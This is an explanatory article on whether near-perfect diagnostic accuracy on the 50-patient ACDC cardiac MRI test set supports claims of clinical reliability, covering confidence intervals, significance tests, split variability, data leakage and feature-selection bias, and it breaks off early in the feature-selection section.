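# Near-perfect accuracy on ACDC and other small medical imaging benchmarks as evidence of clinical reliability

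## What is ACDC, and who has reported near-perfect accuracy on it?

The Automated Cardiac Diagnosis Challenge (ACDC) is a public set of heart MRI examinations from 150 patients at one French hospital. Its organisers released it in 2017 for a competition in which computer programs had to outline the chambers of the heart and sort each patient into one of five diagnostic groups. It has since become a standard benchmark for comparing methods. Fifty of the 150 patients make up the test set, and several groups have reported programs that diagnose 48, 49 or all 50 correctly. Some of these groups present the score as a sign that their program is ready, or nearly ready, for hospitals.

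In *From Motion to Meaning*, Comte, Ceresa and colleagues (2025) describe a program that tracks how the heart muscle deforms during a beat and uses the deformation to estimate how stiff the tissue is. It passes these estimates and the volumes of the heart's chambers to a classifier, a program that takes measurements and returns a diagnosis. The best of the five kinds of classifier they tried was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results into a score for each diagnosis. It reached 98% accuracy on the training patients and "an unprecedented 100% on the test set". The other four scored between 88% and 96% on the same test. Comte and colleagues take the perfect score as evidence that the model "generalizes effectively to unseen data", which they describe as crucial for real clinical settings, and they write of "paving the way for more personalized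 and effective patient care".

### The patients and the images

All 150 examinations come from the University Hospital of Dijon. The hospital acquired them over six years on two Siemens scanners, one of 1.5 tesla and one of 3 tesla, according to *Databases*, the dataset page of CREATIS, the Lyon laboratory that hosts ACDC. They are routine clinical examinations, so image quality varies. Some patients moved, and some scans have banding or noise.

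Each ACDC examination is a cine MRI, a series of 28 to 40 frames that shows the heart moving through one beat. Every frame is a stack of parallel slices across the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, from its base near the valves to its tip. The two most important frames are end-diastole, when the ventricles are fullest, and end-systole, when they are emptiest. In *Deep Learning Techniques for Automatic MRI Cardiac Multi-structures Segmentation and Diagnosis*, the organisers' account of the challenge, Bernard, Lalande and colleagues explain that two experts with 10 and 20 years of experience outlined the left ventricle, the right ventricle and the heart muscle by hand in both frames, and settled their disagreements by consensus. The dataset also gives each patient's height and weight, since a normal heart is larger in a larger body.

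From the two frames anyone can compute the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in a ventricle that it pumps out in one beat:

ejection fraction = (volume at end-diastole − volume at end-systole) ÷ volume at end-diastole

A left ventricle that holds 150 mL of blood when full and 60 mL after contracting has pumped out 90 mL, so its ejection fraction is 90 ÷ 150, or 60%, which is normal. One that holds 250 mL when full and 175 mL after contracting has an ejection fraction of 30%, a sign of a failing heart.

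The organisers sorted the patients into five classes of 30:

- normal hearts;
- previous myocardial infarction, where an old heart attack has left parts of the wall contracting abnormally and the left ventricle pumping weakly;
- dilated cardiomyopathy, where the left ventricle is enlarged and pumps weakly;
- hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, where parts of the muscle are too thick although the heart still pumps well;
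- abnormal right ventricle, where the right chamber is enlarged or pumps weakly.

ACDC's creators started with the patients' medical reports, described each class by cut-offs on measurements such as volume and ejection fraction, and left out patients whose measurements were ambiguous.

### Training set, test set and accuracy

A program of this kind learns from a training set of images and their correct answers. A separate test set, which it has not learned from, stands in for new patients. ACDC has 100 training patients, 20 from each class, and 50 test patients, 10 from each class. During the competition, the organisers kept the test answers private. Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues, who entered with *Automatic Cardiac Disease Assessment on cine-MRI via Time-Series Segmentation* (2017), had the correct diagnoses for only the 100 training patients and got their test results by submitting predictions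 to the organisers' website.

Test accuracy is the share of test patients that a program classifies correctly. With 50 patients, each one counts for two percentage points, so 49 correct answers give 98% and 48 give 96%. Random guessing among five equally sized classes would give an accuracy of about 20%.

Researchers also need to judge a method before they use the test set, but with only 100 training patients they cannot set many aside for this. They usually use cross-validation instead. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the 100 patients into five groups of 20, train on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been tested on once. The average of the five scores is the cross-validated accuracy. Khened, Alex and Krishnamurthi (2018), in *Fully Convolutional Multi-scale Residual DenseNets for Cardiac Segmentation and Automated Cardiac Diagnosis*, compared seven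 classifiers this way, along with a vote among four of them, and found averages between 91% and 97%.

An accuracy "on the training set" can therefore mean either a score on the same patients the classifier learned from, which is usually inflated, or a cross-validated score. The 98% that Comte and colleagues report is probably cross-validated. In their table of individual measurements, the column beside "Testing" is headed "Validation", and all five of their classifiers did slightly better on the test set than on the training set, which would be odd if the training scores came from patients they had learned from.

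### From images to a diagnosis

Most ACDC programs work in three steps. First, a neural network labels every point of the image as left ventricle, right ventricle, heart muscle or background, which is called segmentation. The program then calculates measurements from the labels. It finds a chamber's volume by multiplying the number of points labelled as that chamber by the volume each point occupies. It finds wall thickness by measuring the distance from each point on the inner edge of the muscle to the nearest point on the outer edge, then summarising those distances for each slice. Finally, a classifier uses the measurements to pick one of the five classes.

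Khened and colleagues used 20 such measurements, and four classifiers voted on each patient's class. The vote sometimes confused a previous infarction with dilated cardiomyopathy, because both leave the left ventricle pumping weakly, with similar volumes and ejection fractions. An infarction affects the ventricle's wall in patches, while dilated cardiomyopathy thins it evenly. They therefore added a second classifier, trained only on wall thickness at end-systole, to recheck every patient the vote placed in either class.

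Later groups adopted this two-stage design. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic diagnosis of cardiac magnetic resonance images based on semi-supervised learning*, found that their first stage made no mistakes on normal hearts, thickened hearts and abnormal right ventricles. All its errors were between infarction and dilated cardiomyopathy, and the second stage corrected them all. In *IntelliCardiac*, by Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), the first stage classified two dilated hearts as infarcted and two infarcted hearts as dilated, for 46 correct out of 50 (92%). After the second stage, only one error remained, for 49 out of 50 (98%). In both studies, the improvement from a good score to a near-perfect one came entirely from better separating infarction from dilated cardiomyopathy among 20 test patients.

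Comte and colleagues depart from this pattern by adding measurements of motion and stiffness, and by calculating chamber volumes from the outlines that the experts drew by hand instead of automatic ones. Their 100% is thus the accuracy of a classifier that starts from expert outlines, whereas Khened, Huang and Tsai and their colleagues report scores for systems that go from the image to the diagnosis without human help.

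### The record since 2017

Four teams entered the diagnosis part of the competition. Khened and colleagues won with 96% accuracy, Isensee and colleagues tied with Cetin, Sanroma and colleagues at 92%, and Wolterink and colleagues reached 86%. *A Radiomics Approach to Computer-Aided Diagnosis with Cardiac Cine-MRI* (2019) describes the entry by Cetin, Sanroma and colleagues, who used radiomics, which means computing hundreds of shape, brightness and texture measurements from an outlined region, and then selected a few of them. The website stayed open after the competition, and Khened and colleagues soon reached 100% on the same 50 patients. *Explainable cardiac pathology classification on cine MRI with motion characterization* (2018), by Zheng, Delingette and Ayache, used the motion of the heart wall seven years before Comte and colleagues did, and reached 94%.

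| Method | Year | Test accuracy | Patients correct out of 50 | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolterink and colleagues | 2017 | 86% | 43 | Bernard and colleagues |
| Isensee and colleagues | 2017 | 92% | 46 | Bernard and colleagues |
| Cetin and colleagues | 2017 | 92% | 46 | Bernard and colleagues |
| Khened and colleagues, competition | 2017 | 96% | 48 | Bernard and colleagues |
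| Khened and colleagues, later leaderboard | 2018 | 100% | 50 | Khened and colleagues |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2018 | 94% | 47 | Tsai and colleagues |
| Huang and colleagues | 2024 | 100% | 50 | Huang and colleagues |
| Tsai and colleagues | 2025 | 98% | 49 | Tsai and colleagues |
| Comte and colleagues | 2025 | 100% | 50 | Comte and colleagues |

The perfect score of 2025 followed one by Khened and colleagues in 2018 and another by Huang and colleagues in 2024. Comte and colleagues cite Khened's work, but only the competition paper, where the score was 96%.

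Another error in the literature is that Tsai and colleagues list Khened's method at 90%, which matches the training accuracy that Comte and colleagues quote for it, not the test accuracy. As a result, the 98% that Tsai and colleagues report for their own method looks four points better than the best earlier result, when it is two points below a score that was already seven years old.

*Multi-Stage Segmentation and Cascade Classification Methods for Improving Cardiac MRI Analysis* (Slobodzian, Radiuk et al., 2024) lists an accuracy of 99.8% for "Mahendra et al." (Mahendra is Khened's first name). That figure is impossible on a test of 50 patients, where each patient counts for 2 percentage points.

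Slobodzian and colleagues' own headline figure, 97.2%, has the same defect. They use a cascade of four yes-or-no classifiers. One separates diseases of the left ventricle from everything else, with 96% accuracy. Another separates normal hearts from those with abnormal right ventricles, and a third identifies hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, both without error. The last separates infarction from dilated cardiomyopathy, with 90% accuracy. They average these accuracies along each patient group's route through the cascade, and then across the five groups. But a patient gets the right diagnosis only if every step on the route is right. An accuracy of 96% on 50 patients means two errors, and 90% on the 20 patients in the last step means two more. The cascade therefore diagnoses 46 or 47 of the 50 patients correctly, which is 92% or 94%. That is a respectable result, in line with the 2017 entries, but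 the 97.2% figure isn't comparable with those in the table above.

Several of these groups draw clinical conclusions from the score. Slobodzian and colleagues call their methods "robust and reliable, making them suitable for clinical applications", although their abstract also asks for further validation across imaging protocols. Tsai and colleagues go furthest, listing "clinical readiness" among their contributions on the evidence of 49 correct answers on the ACDC test set. They have built a website around the classifier, where a patient uploads a heart MRI, receives one of the five diagnoses with an explanation, and then decides whether to share it with a doctor.

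Other recent work on ACDC diagnosis combines it with other datasets. *PULSE* (Ghouse, Alsharqi and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to outline the heart, name the disease and draft a report. It uses ACDC as the base for training, then evaluates the network on three other datasets, one of them of ultrasound images. *A versatile foundation model for cine cardiac magnetic resonance image analysis tasks* (2025) adapts a single large model separately to ACDC and to two multi-hospital MRI collections, M&Ms and M&Ms2, each with its own list of diagnoses. *Spatiotemporal graph neural process for reconstruction, extrapolation, and classification of cardiac trajectories* (2025) uses ACDC alongside a task intended to be harder, distinguishing 263 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in the UK Biobank health study from 263 people without heart disease of matching age, sex and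 body size.

The most recent of these studies, *Evaluating the Diagnostic Contribution of Learned Myocardial Motion Beyond Volumetric Indices* (2026), uses five-fold cross-validation on the 100 training patients and does not use the 50 test patients. The researchers repeated the cross-validation with different random splits, then applied models trained on three of the classes to 141 patients from M&Ms, more than half of them scanned on another manufacturer's machines. They disclose that they used the held-out patients to decide when to stop training the motion models, which probably favoured those models. Few of the papers with perfect scores describe their methods as openly.

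### Is the problem solved?

The organisers accepted new submissions until the end of 2022, and until then a research group could learn its test score only from their website. CREATIS's *Leaderboard* (2022) was last updated in November 2022. CREATIS has since declared the challenge closed but left the images and expert outlines open to download, so every group can now compute its own score on the 50 test patients. All the results from 2024 onwards in the table above come from this later period. Access to the test patients' outlines also makes studies like that of Comte and colleagues possible.

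Bernard and colleagues assessed the competition in a 2018 paper whose title ends with the question "Is the Problem Solved?". For diagnosis, their answer was close to yes, as they concluded that well-designed methods "can reach near perfect classification scores". But they cautioned that the finding needed confirmation on more patients, and that readers should treat the scores with care because a single error among 50 patients lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points.

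They were less satisfied with how the methods outlined the heart. The six best methods measured ejection fraction to within five percentage points of the true value in about 87% of patients for the left ventricle, but in only about 59% for the right. An expert also reviewed the outlines from the winning segmentation method, by Isensee and colleagues, and found at least one anatomically impossible slice in 41 of the 50 test patients, such as one showing the right ventricle detached from the heart muscle. These errors had barely affected the usual overlap scores.

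Khened and colleagues offer an explanation for how diagnosis could be almost perfect when so many outlines contained absurd errors. The bad slices lie mostly at the two ends of the ventricle, and those near the tip cover so little area that a mistake there hardly changes the total volume. Such mistakes therefore have little effect on a classifier that works from total volumes. Bernard and colleagues insisted that a doctor who has to sign a report cannot disregard them as easily. A medical report must give the physiological reasons for a diagnosis, so in their view a "diagnostic black box" could not enter practice as it stood, however high its accuracy. They also called for tests on a wider variety of scanners and imaging protocols, studies of other diseases, and approval by regulators.

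A system is clinically reliable when it stays accurate and safe for the patients, scanners, staff and workflow of the hospital that uses it. The patients will include borderline cases and people whose illness is not among ACDC's five classes, whom a classifier trained on ACDC can only misdiagnose. The scanners will come from other manufacturers and will change over the years. Staff must be able to see why the system reached its diagnosis and notice when it has failed, and someone must be responsible for acting on the result. A hospital would want evidence on each of these points before relying on the system, and ACDC's 50 test patients from Dijon provide very little of it.

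## How precise is an accuracy measured on fifty patients and one split?

An accuracy measured on 50 patients is an estimate. Hospitals care about the true accuracy, the share of patients the program would diagnose correctly if it were tested on an unlimited number of patients like those in the test set. A different 50 patients from the same population would probably have produced a slightly different score. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value a stated share of the time, here 95%. The 95% describes the method over many test sets, so we can't know whether a particular interval contains the true accuracy.

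Comte and colleagues report 100% accuracy without a confidence interval. Readers can calculate one from the number of patients and the number of correct predictions.

### The interval around a perfect score

Call the true accuracy *a*, and treat each patient as a separate trial. The program gets the first patient right with probability *a*, the first two with probability *a* × *a*, and all 50 with probability *a*^50. If *a* were 0.80, the chance of a perfect score would be about 1 in 70,000, so nobody need take 80% seriously as the true accuracy of a program that has just scored 50 out of 50. At higher values of *a* a perfect score becomes less surprising, and the lower end of the interval is the point where it stops being surprising enough to rule *a* out. A 95% interval leaves 5% for error, by convention half at each end, which makes the cut-off 2.5%:

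*a*^50 = 0.025, so *a* = 0.025^(1/50) = 0.929

The interval therefore runs from 92.9% to 100%. A program that gets one patient in 14 wrong is still compatible with the result.

Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval. The Wilson interval starts from the bell-curve approximation, and for a perfect score on *n* patients its lower end simplifies to *n* ÷ (*n* + 3.84). With 50 patients that is also 92.9%. One can object that a perfect score leaves no upper end to guard, and spend the whole 5% on the lower one. The limit then rises to 0.05^(1/50), or 94.2%. Medical statisticians have a shortcut for this one-sided version, the rule of three: after *n* patients without an error, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. For ACDC that means an error rate below 6% and an accuracy above 94%. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0.)

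For scores with a few errors the formula is longer but the reasoning is the same. These are the exact intervals for the results published since 2017:

| Correct out of 50 | Accuracy | Exact 95% interval | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 92.9% to 100% | Khened (later leaderboard), Huang, and Comte and colleagues |
| 49 | 98% | 89.4% to 99.9% | Tsai and colleagues |
| 48 | 96% | 86.3% to 99.5% | Khened and colleagues (competition) |
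| 47 | 94% | 83.5% to 98.7% | Zheng and colleagues |
| 46 | 92% | 80.8% to 97.8% | Isensee, and Cetin and colleagues |
| 43 | 86% | 73.3% to 94.2% | Wolterink and colleagues |

Tsai and colleagues list "clinical readiness" among their contributions. That claim rests on an accuracy whose interval extends down to 89.4%, which would mean about one wrong diagnosis in nine.

Accuracy for a single disease is much less certain, because each class has only 10 test patients. If a program gets all 10 right, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is 0.025^(1/10), or 69.2%. A program that misses one dilated heart in five would still get all 10 right about 11% of the time. The good ACDC methods differed from the near-perfect ones in how well they told infarction from dilated cardiomyopathy. That comparison involves 20 test patients, and getting all 20 right gives a lower limit of 83.2%.

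### Intervals that shrink to a point

The Wald interval, the one in most introductory textbooks, fails at or near a perfect score. It is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ *n*). At an accuracy of 1, the term under the root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. At 49 out of 50, it runs from 94.1% to 101.9%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%.

The bootstrap simulates new test sets by resampling the original one, so it cannot include kinds of patients missing from the original 50. A computer picks 50 results at random from the 50 observed, allowing repeats, calculates the accuracy, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those accuracies form the interval. If all 50 results are correct, every resample is perfect and the interval is again 100% to 100%. With one error, the bootstrap gives about 94% to 100%, while the exact method gives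 89.4% to 99.9%.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that an interval such as "100% (95% CI 100–100%)" is misleading because it hides the uncertainty about patients nobody has observed. They tested interval methods on 12 classification and 12 segmentation tasks in medical imaging, with 19 trained models for each task, giving 456 pairings of model and task. For each pairing they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's real outputs and treated it as the truth. They then drew up to 10,000 artificial test sets of each size, computed an interval from each set, and counted how often the intervals contained the true value.

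The Wald interval did badly, as statisticians would expect. With only 10 cases, the Wilson interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, against 88% to 91% for two versions of the bootstrap. Beyond about 25 cases the difference hardly mattered. The simplest bootstrap, described above, was the most dependable method across all the settings tested, but it fails when there are few patients and almost no errors, as in the ACDC papers. The exact interval contained the true accuracy somewhat more than 95% of the time, so it is a little wider than necessary. For 50 out of 50 this makes no practical difference, since the Wilson interval has the same limit.

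### How often a weaker program scores 50 out of 50

The same formula also gives the probability of a perfect score for a program whose true accuracy is known. A program with a true accuracy of 99% gets all 50 test patients right with probability 0.99^50, or 61%. At a true accuracy of 97% the probability is 22%, and at 95% it is 8%. All three programs can therefore get a perfect score on ACDC, even though the first makes one mistake per 100 patients on average and the last makes five.

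To show that a program is at least 99% accurate, a test set needs enough patients that a program with 99% accuracy would probably make at least one error. For a one-sided 95% confidence limit, this means 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 299 patients without an error. One error raises the requirement to 473. Even showing 95% accuracy takes 59 patients without an error. ACDC's test set has only 50, so even a perfect result on it cannot show, at the same confidence level, that a program is at least 95% accurate.

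André and colleagues give more general estimates of the number of cases needed. An interval 10 percentage points wide took about 250 cases in a typical classification task and about 50 in a segmentation task. They attribute this difference to the amount of information in each image. A diagnosis gives one right or wrong answer per patient, whereas an outline can be right or wrong at every point of the image. An interval five points wide around balanced accuracy, which averages the share of cases identified correctly in each class, took about 1,000 cases.

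Those numbers apply to models with ordinary accuracy, and near-perfect models need fewer patients. An interval from 250 cases is 10 points wide when accuracy is about 80%. Errors are rarer when accuracy is close to 100%, so the measured accuracy varies less from sample to sample, which is why 50 out of 50 already has an interval of only seven points. A model that is right 98% of the time would need 150 to 200 patients for an interval about five points wide, which is still three or four times as many as ACDC's test set holds.

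André and colleagues also found that balanced accuracy needs about three times as many cases as plain accuracy for reliable intervals, and that the worst failures came mostly from test sets with very unequal classes. ACDC doesn't have the second problem because its classes are equal in size, so its accuracy and balanced accuracy are identical.

### Comparing two programs on the same patients

Most of the ACDC papers also claim that their new method beats earlier ones. Overlapping confidence intervals do not settle this, because the programs are tested on the same 50 patients and tend to diagnose the same ones correctly. The appropriate tool is McNemar's test, which uses only the patients whom one program diagnoses correctly and the other gets wrong, since only they can show which program is better. If the programs were equally good, each of those patients would be equally likely to favour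 either one.

Suppose one program gets all 50 patients right and another gets 48. They differ on two patients, both in favour of the first program. If the programs were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would happen half the time, just as two fair coins land on the same side half the time. This probability is the p-value, and at 0.5 it gives little evidence that the first program is better. In general, if a perfect program is compared with one that makes *k* errors, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)^*k*. Five errors give 0.06 and six give 0.03, so at the usual 0.05 threshold, a perfect score is significantly better only than a score of 44 or lower.

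Among the entries in the record since 2017, only that of Wolterink and colleagues, with 43 of 50 correct, is significantly worse than a perfect score. The perfect scores of 2018, 2024 and 2025 are not significantly better than the 92% that Isensee and colleagues reached in the original competition. Comte and colleagues compared five classifiers on the test set, and their logistic regression, which scored perfectly, was significantly better only than the worst of the others, a nearest-neighbour method with 44 correct (p = 0.03). That difference is no longer significant after the standard correction for four comparisons, which divides the significance threshold by four.

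Tests of this kind are rare in the field, and so are confidence intervals. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 edition of MICCAI, a large annual conference on medical image computing. Of these papers, 54.8% gave no measure of variability, and only one gave a confidence interval. For the 77 papers with enough detail, the researchers reconstructed the missing intervals by estimating how much each method's overlap score varied from image to image, using a curve fitted to an earlier competition and checked against 56 others. The typical interval was 0.03 wide on an overlap scale from 0 to 1, while the typical lead of the best method over the second best was 0.01. In 65% of the papers, the runner-up's average lay inside the winner's interval.

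That survey covers segmentation, which is statistically easier than classification. A year later, the same group's *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 classification papers from the same conference, along with the segmentation papers. More than 80% printed the best result in bold, and 13% of the classification papers ran a significance test. The median classification test set had 500 images, ten times the size of ACDC's, and the median lead over the next method was one percentage point.

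They then estimated, for each paper with enough information, the probability that the runner-up was really at least as good as the declared winner. This depends on how often both programs are right on the same image, which papers almost never report, so they measured the overlap themselves by running five neural networks on 12 imaging tasks and used the median. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58%. The estimate cannot exceed 50%, because the declared winner scored higher on the test set. The percentages come from only 43 papers, because the others had no separate test set, did not report the accuracy of two methods, or omitted the number of images. The 86% is the share of these papers whose evidence fell short of a standard that most scientific fields treat as a minimum, not the share of claims that are false. The researchers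 calculated that a test set would need at least eight times the usual 500 images to support a lead of one point.

For a perfect score on ACDC nobody has to borrow the overlap, because when one program gets everything right, the only patients on whom the two differ are the other program's errors. The formula of Christodoulou and colleagues then reduces to (1/2)^(*k* + 1) for a rival with *k* errors. Here it stands beside McNemar's test:

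| Rival's score | Rival's errors | McNemar p-value | Probability that the rival is really as good or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 48 | 2 | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| 47 | 3 | 0.25 | 6.3% |
| 46 | 4 | 0.13 | 3.1% |
| 45 | 5 | 0.06 | 1.6% |
| 44 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.8% |
| 43 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.4% |

The two columns differ because McNemar's test counts a lopsided result in either direction, while the formula counts only the direction that occurred and assumes at the start that every possible pair of accuracies is equally likely. The formula therefore gives stronger support to the higher score, and with a 5% threshold it would separate a perfect score from the two 92% entries of 2017. Neither method separates a perfect score from 94%, 96% or 98%.

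### One split out of many

ACDC's organisers could have split its 150 patients into 100 for training and 50 for testing in an enormous number of other ways. Comte and colleagues' classifier got two of the 100 training patients wrong and none of the 50 test patients. It labelled a dilated heart as infarcted and a thickened heart as normal.

Suppose these two patients are hard, the other 148 are easy, and all 150 are split at random into 100 for training and 50 for testing. The chance that neither hard patient lands in the test set is (100/150) × (99/149), or 44%. The chance that exactly one does is 45%, and the chance that both do is 11%. The same program would then score 100%, 98% or 96% depending on the split. ACDC's organisers did not split the patients entirely at random, since they kept 10 of each class for testing, but the two hard patients come from different classes, so the chance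 that neither is in the test set is (2/3)², which is still 44%.

This picture is simplified, because which patients are hard depends partly on which ones the program has learned from, so a new split might also produce new errors. But it shows how little separates the two scores. The exact interval for 98 correct out of 100 is 93.0% to 99.8%, and the lower end for 50 out of 50 is almost the same, at 92.9%. If the training score does come from cross-validation, it is about as strong evidence for the program as the perfect test score. Neither score accounts for how the researchers picked their measurements, which can inflate both.

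All five of Comte's classifiers scored higher on the test set than in cross-validation. This is only weak evidence that the 50 test patients are a slightly easy group, because all five comparisons use the same people. The classifiers may also have trained on more patients for the final test than during cross-validation, and in Comte's experiment accuracy rose with training set size, passing 90% at about 60 patients.

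Cross-validation shows some of this variation because it scores several small groups of patients instead of one. Khened and colleagues compared several classifiers, and the standard deviation of each one's accuracy across the five groups, or folds, was between two and six percentage points. With 20 patients in a fold, each patient accounts for five points, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about four points for a classifier that is right 96% of the time. When they trained the classifiers only to separate infarction from dilated cardiomyopathy, with eight patients in a fold, one classifier's standard deviation reached 11 points.

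*Evaluating the Diagnostic Contribution of Learned Myocardial Motion Beyond Volumetric Indices* repeated its cross-validation, changing only the seed, which fixes random choices such as which patient goes into which fold. A small network that used only eight clinical measurements reached 88.4% accuracy on the five classes, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds. Two versions that used only learned heart motion reached 42.3% and 38.3%, with standard deviations of about 10 points. In a separate test on the 40 patients with infarction or dilated cardiomyopathy, adding measurements of regional strain (how far each part of the heart wall stretches or shortens) to the clinical ones raised accuracy from 87.5% to 90%. The researchers note that this gain is one patient and report a p-value of 1.00.

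The spread across seeds understates the uncertainty in the accuracy because every seed scores the same 100 people. It reflects variation from the shuffle and the training, but not from which patients happened to come to the hospital. Christodoulou's group report that none of the 2023 conference's classification papers that gave a standard deviation had computed it on an independent test set, and that the spread across cross-validation folds is a biased estimate of the real uncertainty.

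The most direct measurement of how much the choice of split can change a result comes from *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size* (An, Park and colleagues, 2021). The researchers took MRI measurements from 167 patients and trained a classifier to tell glioblastoma, an aggressive cancer that starts in the brain, from a tumour that had spread there from elsewhere. They set aside 30% of the patients, about 50, for testing, and repeated the random division 1,000 times. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with one disease above a randomly chosen patient with the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

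Over the 1,000 splits, the test AUC averaged 0.928, with a standard deviation of 0.038. In one split the classifier reached 0.888 in cross-validation on the training patients and 0.995 on the test patients, similar to the ACDC scores. In another it reached 0.980 in cross-validation and only 0.761 on the test patients. On a harder task, grading tumours of the brain's lining in 258 patients, one split gave 0.882 in cross-validation and 0.667 in the test, and another gave 0.709 and 0.911. An and colleagues chose these extreme cases from the 1,000 splits, and the typical gap between the two scores was smaller, 0.039 for the first task and 0.054 for the second. But a team that makes only one split can't tell whether it is typical or extreme. More careful validation inside the training set helped in moderate cases, but no method closed the gap in the ten splits with the worst mismatch.

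Training and test scores often move in opposite directions because both sets come from the same fixed pool of patients, so any easy patient in one is missing from the other. *Classification performance bias between training and test sets* describes this pattern in 700 women with a very early form of breast cancer, where the task was to predict from their mammograms whether surgery would find invasive cancer. Across repeated reshuffles, logistic regression did worse in testing on the splits where it did better in training. Matching the two sets for age, lesion size and the share of invasive cancers reduced the discrepancies between the scores only slightly.

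The split is seldom the largest influence on a score. In *Comparative performances of machine learning algorithms in radiomics and impacting factors*, a comparison across ten datasets, the dataset mattered most, and the division into training and test sets explained 9% of the variation in performance. That is reassuring if the question is whether a task is feasible, but less so for ACDC, where the argument is about differences of one to four patients.

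The labels for all 150 patients are now public, so a research group could split the patients into training and test sets many times and report the spread of scores. The small number of patients would still limit precision. If each patient took a turn in the test set and a program diagnosed all 150 correctly, the lower end of the exact interval would be roughly 97.6%.

### Why the split must go by patient

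Researchers can get more data by treating each slice of an MRI examination as a separate example. In ACDC, 100 training patients supply about 1,800 outlined slices. But neighbouring slices of one heart look alike, so if researchers split the slices at random, nearly every test slice will have a similar slice from the same patient in the training set, with the same diagnosis. A network can then succeed by matching a test slice to a patient in the training set, without having learned anything about the disease. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model before testing.

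Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three standard image networks to tell patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using eight brain scan slices from each person. They split the data once by person, keeping each person's slices together, and once by slice, shuffling all the slices so that one person's could land in both the training and test sets. On ten samples of 34 people each, drawn from a larger public collection, the networks classified 54% to 57% of slices correctly when the data were split by person, barely better than guessing, and about 99% when they were split by slice. With 200 people the gap was smaller but still wide, at 66% to 69% by person and 94% to 99% by slice.

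In their most telling experiment, Yagis and colleagues gave each of the 200 people a random diagnosis, so nothing in the images could predict it. Accuracy was about 50% with the split by person, as expected, and about 95% with the split by slice. All of the accuracy above 50% must have come from matching slices to people. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks learned the training examples far better than they generalised. With the real diagnoses, a better-tuned network might have scored higher on the split by person and so narrowed the gap, but better tuning cannot explain the 95% accuracy with random labels.

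The practice is hard to rule out in published work. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a systematic review, found that around 31% of its studies used slices or patches of scans, and that these studies seldom reported whether they had kept each person on one side of the split. Public datasets can also have this flaw. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a popular source of brain-tumour images that contains 3,064 slices from only 233 patients, about 13 each. In one public collection that reuses those slices, 201 test images could be matched to their originals, and 192 of them (95.5%) had another slice from the same patient in the training set. The matched images are only an eighth of that test set, so the amount of overlap in the rest is unknown.

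Knowing that a split has overlap is not enough to determine how much the score is inflated, so researchers score the same images under splits with and without overlap. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) makes this comparison on 3,064 slices, but cautions that the difference is not purely the effect of recognising patients, because a new split also changes the mix of images in each set.

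ACDC's official split is by patient, so scores on its 50 test patients don't have this fault. Groups that cross-validate on the training patients have to keep each patient's images in a single fold themselves. The learned-motion study did this, and it combined the predictions for a patient's slices into one diagnosis before scoring it.

Counting slices instead of patients makes the interval too narrow, even without leakage. If each test patient has about 20 outlined slices, ACDC's test set contains about 1,000. Getting all of them right would give a lower limit of 99.6% if each slice counted as an independent trial, but the test set has only 50 patients, so the limit should be 92.9%. If there is also leakage, the score itself is invalid, and a narrow interval doesn't reveal this. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, a network that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease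 from recordings of the brain's electrical activity reached 99.8%, with an interval of 99.1% to 100%, when segments from the same person could be in both the training and test sets.

### New patients like the old ones

Every interval in this section assumes, as André and colleagues do, that the test set is a random sample of the population the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and that its members are independent of each other. The ACDC test patients meet this assumption only for a narrow population. The 92.9% limit applies to further patients from Dijon, selected by the same rules and in the same equal proportions. The uncertainty is larger for any other group of patients, and it cannot be calculated from the score of 50 out of 50 alone.

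The equal proportions of ACDC's five patient groups can by themselves have a large effect on accuracy. Suppose a program is always right about normal hearts, thickened hearts and abnormal right ventricles, but right only 90% of the time when the patient has an infarction or a dilated heart. Its true accuracy on ACDC's mix of patients is 96%, and it would get all 50 test patients right about 12% of the time. In a heart-failure clinic where every patient has an infarction or a dilated heart, the same program would misdiagnose one patient in ten.

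## How does choosing features inflate accuracy?

The intervals in the previous section assume that a research group scored its program on patients whose data it had not used to build the program. Feature selection often breaks that assumption. A feature is any measurement a classifier can use, such as ejection fraction or wall thickness, and feature selection means choosing a few features from a long list. If a group picks the features that give the highest accuracy on certain patients and then reports the accuracy on those same patients, part of the score is luck, because features that happened to suit those patients were more likely to be chosen. The optimistic bias is the amount by which the score exceeds the accuracy on new patients from the same population.

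### Accuracy from coin tosses

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin 567 times for each of 100 patients, 50 with a disease and 50 without. Each round of 100 tosses, one per patient, is a feature, and heads predicts the disease. The features carry no information, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. By chance, though, most of them will be right for 45 to 55 of these patients, and the best will be right for about 65. If the researcher reports only the best one, the reported accuracy will be about 65%.

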